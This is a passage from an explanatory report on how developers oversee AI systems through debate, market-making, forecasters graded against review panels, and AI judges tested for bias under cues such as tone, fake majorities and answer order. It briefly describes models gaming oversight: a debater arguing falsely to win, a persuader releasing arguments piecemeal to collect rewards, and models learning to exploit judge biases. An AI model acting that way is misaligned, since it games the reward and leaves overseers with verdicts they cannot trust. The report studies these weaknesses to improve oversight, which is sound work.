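A developer can run a debate without knowing the right answer, which is a large practical advantage over an accuracy bonus. Liu and colleagues could pay $0.50 for a correct verdict only because they knew who the culprit was, whereas a debater's reward depends only on who wins. But that reward also does nothing to correct a judge who is consistently wrong. If most judges reject a true answer even after hearing the best case for it, a model rewarded for winning will argue for the false one.

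## Forecasters paid to predict outcomes and later verdicts

A debater is rewarded for convincing a judge, but a developer can also reward a person or an AI model for making accurate predictions. Sometimes the prediction can be checked against events, such as whether a program crashes in its first month of use. Often only a slower and more expensive review can settle the question, so the forecaster has to predict what the reviewers will conclude.

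This kind of oversight can save a lot of money. If a careful review costs $200, reviewing 1,000 outputs costs $200,000. A developer could instead get a forecast for every output, send a random 50 for review at a cost of $10,000, and pay the forecaster according to those 50 verdicts. The forecaster doesn't know which outputs the developer will pick, so they have a reason to take care over all 1,000.

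### Predicting what a judge will believe

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, built a training method around such predictions in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It uses a human judge and two models, a predictor and a persuader. In the simplest version, the judge has to answer a yes-or-no question:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will end up answering yes.
2. The persuader writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that estimate.
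3. The predictor takes the argument into account and makes a new estimate.
4. The models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.

Training rewards the predictor for matching the judge's final belief and the persuader for moving the estimate. The developer then discards the persuader. If the method works, people can ask the predictor a question and learn what they would think after hearing all the relevant arguments.

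The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. Suppose a share costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the judge says yes. A trader with an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 60% can buy shares, present the argument and expect to make 20 cents per share. When no argument offers a profit, the price already reflects all of them. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the idea to groups of language models, which buy and sell claims at prices set by an automated market maker.

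Hubinger's method requires both models to optimize only for the current step. A persuader that planned ahead could release its argument in small pieces and collect a reward for each one.

The judge also has a harder job than in a debate. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that a debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, whereas this judge has to reach the right conclusion. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,000 numbers, and the judge can check only one addition at a time. Two debaters can keep splitting the list and arguing about the half they disagree on, which takes about 10 steps. The persuader would have to show the judge nearly 1,000 additions. Hubinger replied that the persuader could quote the predictor's own answers for each half of the list, but then the judge would have to trust sums they couldn't check.

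Hubinger concedes that a judge may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. In that case, a perfectly trained predictor would report the judge's mistaken belief.

### Why forecasters learn the reviewers' mistakes

Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. A review panel finds only a third of such flaws and raises no false alarms, so it has a 10% chance of reporting one. A forecaster who knows all this can expect the following average Brier scores, where lower is better:

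| Forecast | Scored against the panel's verdict | Scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

If the developer grades forecasts against the panel, the forecaster scores better by giving the lower figure, even though they know the real risk is three times as high. A developer that would delay a release at a 20% risk would then release this system on time.

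Even if a developer knew that the panel finds a third of flaws, multiplying the forecast by three might not give the true risk, because the panel probably finds some kinds of flaw more easily than others. For example, a system might have an 11% chance of containing an obvious flaw that the panel would catch nine times in ten. The forecast would be about 10%, and multiplying it by three would give about 30%, far above the true risk of 11%.

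More skilled forecasters don't solve the problem, because a model that learns which flaws the panel tends to miss will give a lower probability that the panel finds a flaw in those cases. Forecasting a slow review can still be useful if the alternative is a quick one that finds even fewer flaws, but the forecasts will reflect any bias the slow reviewers have.

### When people see how a scoring rule pays

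Even with a trustworthy reference answer, the forecaster has to report what they believe. The quadratic scoring rule should encourage this, but people who dislike risk may move their reports towards 50% to narrow the gap between a good payment and a bad one. Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to avoid this problem. It offers a single fixed prize, and a better forecast raises the chance of winning it:

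chance of winning = 1 − (q − y)²,

where q is the stated probability and y the outcome, as in the quadratic rule. Anyone who simply wants the best chance of the prize should report honestly, however they feel about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their true beliefs when accuracy gives them the best chance of a prize. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then had to state that probability, so they only had to repeat the number. The researchers told every student that an accurate answer gave the best chance of winning $8.

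About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. The versions differed in how much students learned about the chances of winning. These are the shares of answers that didn't match the probability the students had just read:

| What students learned | All questions | Questions where the probability wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty gave the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Also a short description of the prize draw | 24.5% | 27.8% |
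| Also the exact chances for each answer, and a calculator to combine them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The exact chances without the calculator | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Students who saw the exact chances gave about twice as many false answers as those who saw no figures, and the errors tended towards 50%. In another version, students learned their chances only from feedback after each round. Their rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

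The chances of winning explain why reporting 50% is tempting. When the chance of red is 80%, a student who honestly reports 80% wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these figures to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance to 83% because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look like a good trade because the student gains 15 points if the urn is blue and loses only 5 if it is red. Some students settled on 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked.

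The calculator removed the lean towards 50%, but students still gave many false answers. A dislike of risk didn't explain the errors, since students who avoided risk in other choices were no more likely to give false answers. The problem also occurred with the quadratic rule, where showing students the incentives raised the rate of false answers from 25.6% to 39.2%.

The experiment shows that explaining the payment made students less honest, but not that paying them did, because every student could win the same prize. It also tested only whether people would report a number they already had, not whether they would work to find one. But the lean towards 50% persisted when students had to estimate a probability themselves. After drawing coloured balls from the chosen urn, students who saw the figures answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases where the evidence favoured one urn, compared with 2.9%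 for those who didn't see them.

When people all lean towards 50%, their answers can hide real differences between them. Danz and colleagues also asked students how likely they were to win an adding contest. Among students who saw no figures, men put their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

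In safety reviews, this bias would matter most for rare dangers. A reviewer who thinks there is a 1% chance that a flaw is present but reports 11% lowers their chance of winning by only one percentage point. If many reviewers do this, their average will overstate small risks and understate large ones.

Withholding the figures would reduce the bias, but Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with that solution because incentives are supposed to encourage honesty. Annotators who receive weekly bonuses would also gradually learn how the bonuses work. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular ways of paying for stated beliefs discourage truthful answers.

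They suggest asking simpler questions with clearer rewards. If a developer would delay a release at a 20% risk, it could ask only whether the risk is above or below 20%. It could pay $4 for "above" if a flaw turns up and $1 for "below" if none does. Someone who believes the risk is exactly 20% expects 80 cents from either answer. Someone who believes it is 30% expects $1.20 from "above" and 70 cents from "below", a much larger difference than the pennies at stake under the quadratic rule.

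### Contests that pay only the winner

Forecasting contests often pay only the people with the best scores, which encourages exaggeration. Suppose 20 people all know that each of five unrelated events has a 90% chance of happening. If everyone reports 90% and the organiser breaks ties at random, each person has a 5% chance of the prize. Someone who instead reports 100% on all five wins outright if every event happens, which has a 59% chance. If any event doesn't happen, she comes last. Her expected total Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.50 instead of 0.45, but her chance of the prize is about twelve times as high.

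The others can exaggerate too. Suppose ten people compete on a single question, and each thinks there is a 70% chance that the answer is yes. If seven report 100% and three report 0%, each has a 10% chance of winning the prize, and nobody can improve their chances by changing their report. None has reported their real belief, although the group's average is still 70%.

A developer who combines many forecasts might therefore lose little, but one who acts on the winner's forecasts would be following someone who took a lucky gamble. Paying all forecasters according to their own scores avoids the problem, but it divides the same money among more people.

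### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions take decades to resolve, and others never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters to predict one another. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast.

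If everyone expects the other team to look hard for the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same. But people could also coordinate on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all guess zero, all report 100 million after a quick search, or all report 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who gives a different answer loses the prize. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always research the question carefully, and if they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure.

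A forecaster also has no reason to use private information, such as an obscure but important article, if the other team will miss it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 online workers to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 prizes for matching the actual outcomes. Another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in an earlier forecasting tournament. In the third group, the researchers awarded the prizes at random. The table shows median error scores, standardised so that lower is better:

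| Group | Best estimates | Estimates of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Prizes for matching outcomes and prizes for matching superforecasters both improved the best estimates by nearly a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the effect of pay on the Cognitive Reflection Test. For the full range of estimates, prizes for matching outcomes worked significantly better. The researchers measured squared error, which combines noise and bias, so the results don't show whether the prizes reduced bias.

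The test conditions were also more favorable to reciprocal scoring than many real uses would be. The workers were predicting the answers of superforecasters who had a direct incentive to be right, because they were competing for prizes for matching the outcomes. On a question that never resolves, neither team has that incentive. Only the five best forecasters in each group won prizes, so both groups also had some incentive to gamble.

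The second experiment used the method as intended. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters also predicted total deaths from the pandemic, and their median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. One pandemic isn't enough to show a lasting bias, and the 2020 total was still within the range the forecasters considered plausible. But a developer who saw only that the two teams agreed would have had no warning that both were too low.

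### Superforecasters and the speed of AI progress

Reciprocal scoring relies on people with strong records, and many of the best records come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock that won a US government forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. *Research summary prediction polling* describes how the project assigned volunteers to different conditions to see what made them more accurate. Short training in probability and working in teams both helped. Neither is a form of pay, and both can give people methods or facts they would otherwise lack.

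The project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. That is impressive, but the measure is lenient because a forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%, and "no" is the obvious answer to many questions about whether a government will fall or a war will start.

Superforecasters have done much worse on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts Todd examined were his own:

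| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

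Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because AI progress had recently sped up, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large one later. Both errors came from a lack of knowledge, and forecasters offered a bonus would still not have known which trend to follow.

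It is unclear whether the superforecasters and experts in Todd's comparison earned more for accurate answers. Company leaders had no accuracy bonus and had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, yet their public predictions were among the closest. They may have benefited from seeing their companies' unreleased models. Because nobody randomly assigned payments, the comparison can't show how paying for accuracy would have changed the predictions.

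Forecasters also did not make the shared error on every question. Todd notes that most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a different survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

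Many of these misses may come from a single mistake about the overall pace of AI progress. If AI improves faster than forecasters expect, it will beat their forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue together. The same forecasters could be too optimistic next time if progress slows.

Reciprocal scoring could have discouraged anyone who saw the faster trend from saying so. Karger and colleagues' model includes a forecaster who cares about the truth with weight α and about a prize for matching others with weight π. Her best forecast is

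f = (αt + πm) / (α + π),

where t is her own estimate and m is what she expects others to say. Suppose she expects AI to score 90% on a test but thinks other people will say 30%. If π is four times α, she should report 42%. If the organiser doubles the prize, she should report 37%, even further from what she believes.

Karger and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so a forecaster has no reason to expect others to disagree with her. They suggest recruiting people with strong track records to make the assumption realistic. The superforecasters had such records, but mostly on geopolitical questions.

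### AI models as forecasters

AI models have recently become about as good as skilled people at short-term forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

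de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes similar results elsewhere. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically level with skilled forecasters on its own test, and in August they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

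Using more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. When Wilson pooled all 274 systems in the summer comparison, their combined forecast trailed the professionals by 12 points. Averaging can cancel out unrelated errors, but here it also gave weight to many weaker systems.

Developers can train models to forecast by rewarding them according to how well their predictions match the outcomes of past questions. The questions must concern events after the model's original training data ends, or the model may remember the answers. In one project, researchers trained a small 8-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on events from May to August 2025. It became competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Its calibration also improved on other kinds of test, and its long-term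 predictions contradicted one another less often.

A model can become better calibrated (less overconfident or underconfident on average) and contradict itself less while still repeating its reviewers' errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw and the reviewers find 100 of them. A model that gives every system a 10% chance of a bad verdict is perfectly calibrated against those reviews. The developer would need better reviews to find the other 200 flawed systems, because even a perfect forecast of the current verdicts would miss them.

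## AI judges offered money, more reasoning or newer models

Training a model on outcomes or verdicts takes data and computing power. A developer who already has an AI judge can try changes that need less of both, such as promising it a payment in the prompt, letting it reason for longer or switching to a newer model. Promises of money have made no measurable difference. More reasoning usually makes judges' verdicts steadier. Newer models have nearly stopped favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt, but they react more strongly than some older ones to tone and padding.

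### Promised payments

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and copying out distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five sets of instructions. In one set, the researchers promised 50 cents for every correct answer, and in another they said there was no payment. In two more, they repeated these conditions but told the model it was a human participant. The last set mentioned neither money nor people.

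The models averaged 68.1% without pay and 68.6% with the promised bonus. When the instructions described the model as human, the average was 68.6% with or without the bonus. Each set of instructions produced 3,680 answers, so a true gain of more than about three percentage points is unlikely. Belotti and colleagues also found no pattern of some models improving while others got worse. Most differences for a single model on a single task were ten points or less, or two answers out of 20, and a model that did better on one task often did worse on the next.

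These tasks were puzzles and didn't involve judging other models' answers. The models were also close to perfect on four of the eight tasks, which left little room to improve there. But they counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time, which left plenty of room to improve on a task that mostly requires patience from a person.

A team at the Wharton business school tested larger promises, as well as threats, on two hard benchmarks, including a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, and found no significant improvement overall (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025, *Prompting Science Report 3*). The promised tips ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion, according to Ukranews' *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*. Search Engine Journal reports that some of the unusual prompts improved answers to particular questions by up to 36%, but the researchers could not predict which questions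 would benefit. A developer who tried a tip on a handful of questions could easily mistake one of these gains for a real effect.

### Why a promise is not an accuracy incentive

An accuracy incentive affects people because they gain from being right. In these experiments, the promise of payment was only text in the prompt, and nobody paid the models. Each answer was a separate request, so a model could not learn from one question that answering the next correctly would earn a reward.

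Text alone can change a model's answers, so it was reasonable to test a promise of money. Models learn from human writing, in which people often work harder for money, and the promise might have led them to imitate a more careful worker. A similar sentence claiming that most people prefer one answer does sway some AI judges, but the promise of money had no such effect.

Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a language model cannot adjust its effort, because every request triggers a fixed computation. This claim is too strong for models that write out their reasoning first, since they can write more or less of it. The researchers had already set this reasoning to "high" where they could and capped the length of each response, which may have left the models little room to increase it. Rewards can affect a model's judgments if a developer trains it on correct verdicts, because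 the training changes how it judges later cases.

Belotti and colleagues also suggest that researchers could vary pay to detect participants who secretly use a chatbot, if a person's performance changes with pay and a chatbot's does not. A company that looked only at its annotators' accuracy couldn't rely on this method, because people's accuracy often doesn't respond to pay either. Time might be a better signal, since the Nairobi students thought for 39% longer when the stakes were high.

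### Reasoning as the counterpart of effort

An AI judge's closest equivalent to effort is the reasoning it writes before its verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this reasoning with Qwen3, a set of small open models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better.

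For the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy from about 79% to 90% and used less than twice as much computation. Showing the model seven solved examples, without reasoning, raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much.

The researchers then made changes that shouldn't affect the verdict and measured how often it stayed the same:

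| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming a well-known system or a human expert as the author | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Giving an answer's author a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant detail about an answer's author | 89.2% | 93.8% |
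| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning helped on every test, but most where the judge could work out which answer was right. On reasoning problems, swapping the order of the answers changed 24% of verdicts without reasoning and 4% with it. On difficult chat questions, where the difference in quality is often subtle, the share fell only from 27% to 20%.

Reasoning also couldn't make up for a lack of ability. It raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 64% to 83% on ordinary chat questions, but accuracy on difficult chat questions and on safety stayed below 50%, worse than random guessing. The 4-billion-parameter model judged safety questions more accurately with a written list of criteria (95%) than with reasoning (88%). Similarly, people who lack a method improve more when they are given one than when they try harder.

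These percentages don't separate systematic bias from noise. Both versions of the judge generated text partly at random, so some verdicts would have changed even if the researchers had sent the same prompt twice. Reasoning may have made the judge more consistent as well as less biased.

### Larger reasoning models as judges

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. They compared DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't. They also compared Llama 3.3 with a reasoning model built from it. In one test, a sentence in the prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer. In another, the prompt cited an authority in support of it. The table gives average accuracy before and after each addition, over four sets of preference questions for the majority and four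 sets of factual questions for the authority:

| Judge | False majority | Misleading authority |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% → 39% | 64% → 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 70% → 50% | 84% → 73% |
| Llama 3.3 | 74% → 37% | 57% → 43% |
| Llama 3.3, reasoning version | 68% → 40% | 57% → 38% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning gives no extra protection against a false majority on preference questions. Their figures are slightly more favorable to reasoning, because the reasoning model in both pairs lost less accuracy than the other model. But each reasoning model still lost at least 20 points, while GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, lost only about 7. Reasoning had mixed results against the misleading authority. DeepSeek-R1 lost half as much accuracy as DeepSeek-V3, but the reasoning version of Llama lost more than the original. The models in each pair also differ in their training,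 so switching reasoning on and off in a single model is a cleaner test.

The researchers suspected that reasoning models treat the first answer as rough work and the last as the conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 was right 81% of the time when the better answer came last and 70% when it came first. Inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers pushed verdicts further towards the later one. But DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, had a larger gap, 89% against 55%, so the bias probably comes from something the DeepSeek models share, such as their training data.

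A developer can also tell a judge what to watch for. When the prompt cited a false majority, the five judges in the study averaged 47% accuracy on one set of preference questions. A general instruction to check for bias raised this to 57%, a list of specific biases to 66%, and solved examples to 74%. On chemistry questions, the general instruction worked best, raising accuracy from 50% to 58%, while the list of biases slightly reduced it.

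*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested step-by-step reasoning with five AI judges and found a statistically significant gain for only one, Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human preferences 7.3 points more often. The study also found a formatting bias, which the other reasoning experiments didn't test. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings, bullets and bold text to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers.

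### Separating bias from inconsistency

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how often irrelevant changes affect an AI judge's verdict, beyond the verdict changes that happen by chance. The researchers used CALM, a collection of tests for bias in AI judges. Each test starts with a pair of answers, one labelled better, and adds a cue such as a fake citation. They covered nine of CALM's twelve biases and added three tests of their own. They told every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

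They also sent each original prompt twice. Their measure, which they call the excess, is

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repetition.

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts when it sees the same prompts again, and 26 when the prompts contain a fake citation. The 16 extra changes are an estimate of the bias. Counting all 26 as bias would make an erratic judge look more biased than it is. The estimate can be slightly low, because a random change sometimes reverses one that the citation caused.

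In one test, the researchers added flaws to the better answer's reasoning, so the judge should have changed its verdict. The measure for this test counts the flaws the judge missed, again allowing for chance.

The judges included two language models from 2024 and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts, with the lowest and highest result for each group of newer judges:

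| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Language models of 2026 | Probability models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Most people said to prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Worse answer credited to a famous model | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
| Fake citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Fake citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
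| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Padding in the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding in the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
| Irrelevant detail | 4 | 5 | 1–7 | 1–6 |
| Author's identity | 4 | 3 | 0–2 | 2–9 |
| Broken reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 2–10 | 1–12 |

### What newer judges got right and wrong

Position bias, the habit of favouring an answer because of where it appears, had almost disappeared from the 2026 language models. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the excess is clearly above 5 per 100. None of the five models met that threshold when the answers swapped places, or when the prompt mentioned a majority or a famous model.

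Verbosity bias, or favouring longer answers, had reversed in the 2026 judges, which marked down the padded answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured. Padding the better answer lowered the 2026 judges' typical accuracy from 97% to 85% but raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 86% to 95%. The original CALM test padded only the worse answer, where a dislike of padding looks like good judgement, so it would have shown almost no bias in the newer models.

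The same problem appeared when researchers added fake citations. Adding one to the worse answer raised the 2026 judges' typical accuracy from 67% to 89%, but adding one to the better answer cut it to 31%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only judge that still favoured citations. The others may have been right to distrust them, because they were invented and some were implausible. A test with real citations could show whether these judges penalise those too.

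Emotional tone had the largest effect. The researchers used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. These are the shares of correct verdicts before and after it rewrote the better answer in this way:

| Judges | Original | Better answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% |
| Language models of 2026, typical | 97% | 30% |
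| Probability models, typical | 99% | 42% |

Tone affected the weakest judge least, but this doesn't prove that stronger judges are less reasonable. Both answers in these pairs were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. In one pair, the worse answer worked out the price of a pen correctly, but in slang. Rewriting an answer in a fearful or angry tone may make it less clear, which could give a judge good reason to prefer the other one. No people judged the rewritten pairs, so the fall in accuracy is an upper limit on the effect of bias.

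Averaged over all twelve tests, the excess was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the typical 2026 language model. The newer judges had different biases from GPT-4o but about as much bias overall. However, the average depends on which cues the researchers chose to test. A developer whose judge compares answers in a fixed order but never sees citations would gain a lot from the newer models.

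### Why good calibration did not protect the probability models

The probability models appeal to developers because they cost about 1/37 as much as the 2026 language models and answer about six times as fast. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same preference questions again. But all eight were still systematically biased. The position of an answer affected their verdicts, and its tone affected them strongly.

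Across all eight models, better calibration did not go with less bias. Lukassen and colleagues measured calibration on the original prompts. On the preference questions, the best-calibrated model, D1, had an average gap of 7 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The worst, Solar Decide, had a gap of 25 points, and was 90% sure on average but right only 67% of the time. Yet D1 had the larger average excess, 11.7 compared with Solar Decide's 7.8.

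A model can be well calibrated on ordinary answers and still react to a cue that those answers rarely contain. Low stated confidence is a partial warning sign, because most cues mainly reverse close verdicts. Outside the tests of tone and of citations in the better answer, cues reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. But an emotional rewrite of the better answer reversed about half of even these confident verdicts.

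A cue can also do harm without reversing a verdict. For the typical probability model, a swap, a claimed majority, a citation or an emotional tone moved the probability by more than 10 points without changing the verdict on about a fifth of prompts. A model trained with these probabilities as rewards could learn to exploit the cue even though the judge's verdicts looked sound.

Two of the probability models, Clef and Perplexity Decider, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the language-model judges. Beyond the changes expected by chance, a claimed majority changed 6 of 100 verdicts by the original model, but 26 and 27 by the two versions. The original wrote a short explanation before its verdict and the versions didn't, which may account for part of the difference. But the versions also had further training and received the question in a different format, so the comparison can't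 isolate the effect of explaining a verdict.

A simple remedy for position bias is to ask for a verdict with the answers in both orders and average the two probabilities. This doubles the cost, and it changed the models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

### Stronger judges and repeated votes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that position and verbosity bias shrink but don't disappear in stronger judges. On LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers often look appealing, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts by the smallest Qwen3 model tested and between 12% and 15% of verdicts by several versions of MiniMax, a stronger model. Adding meaningless padding changed about 55% of the small model's verdicts and 13% of MiniMax's.

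Newer versions were not reliably more accurate. No MiniMax release had a statistically significant gain in accuracy over the one before it. Among the Qwen3 models, increasing the size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. But the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons.

The researchers also asked the same judge for several verdicts on each question and took the majority. This removed little error because the judges tended to repeat their mistakes. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors in repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By the standard formula for correlated votes, five verdicts were equivalent to about 1.0 independent verdict from Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 from MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one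 verdict to 48.2% with five.

### Panels of different AI judges

Yang and colleagues combined different models in panels, but the panels were less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors had been unrelated. Kohli's nine judges had the same weakness and were equivalent to about two independent votes.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five newer judges on 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a vote from the user who had asked the question. Three of the judges, each from a different company, all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the pairs where all three picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% that would be expected if their disagreements were unrelated.

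Some of these shared disagreements may not be mistakes by the judges. If 15% of users had picked an answer that most readers would reject, three perfect judges would all disagree with those votes. Han and Kim had only one vote per pair, so they couldn't tell whether a disagreement came from a careless user or biased judges. When they combined the votes to decide which of two chatbots people preferred, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion in only one of 23 comparisons, which suggests that unusual votes explain much of the shared disagreement.

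The majority verdict of all five judges matched the users' ranking of the chatbots less closely than either of the two best judges did alone. Those two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were small, inexpensive models. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed with users less often, although that doesn't make their verdicts less correct.

The five judges reached the same result in both orders on only 79% to 89% of pairs. This may not conflict with the near-absence of position bias in the CALM tests, because the figure includes random changes and the judges could also call a tie, which gave them another way to be inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was a judge in both studies. In the CALM tests it kept 93% of its verdicts after a swap and 96% after a simple repetition, so most of its changes after a swap were noise.

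Cues that mislead one AI judge often mislead others. In the CALM tests, when an emotional rewrite reversed one 2026 language model's verdict, it also reversed another's 81% of the time. When the first model's verdict held, the rewrite reversed the other's only 10% of the time. A panel of these models would usually make the same mistake, and their agreement would make the wrong verdict look reliable.

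## Training AI judges with a reward for correct verdicts

Unlike a promise of money in a prompt, reinforcement learning changes the judge itself by making rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewarding verdicts that match a reference answer tends to remove biases that lower the judge's score on its training examples, but it preserves those that raise it.

### How the training works

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two judges from Meta's Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The method repeats four steps:

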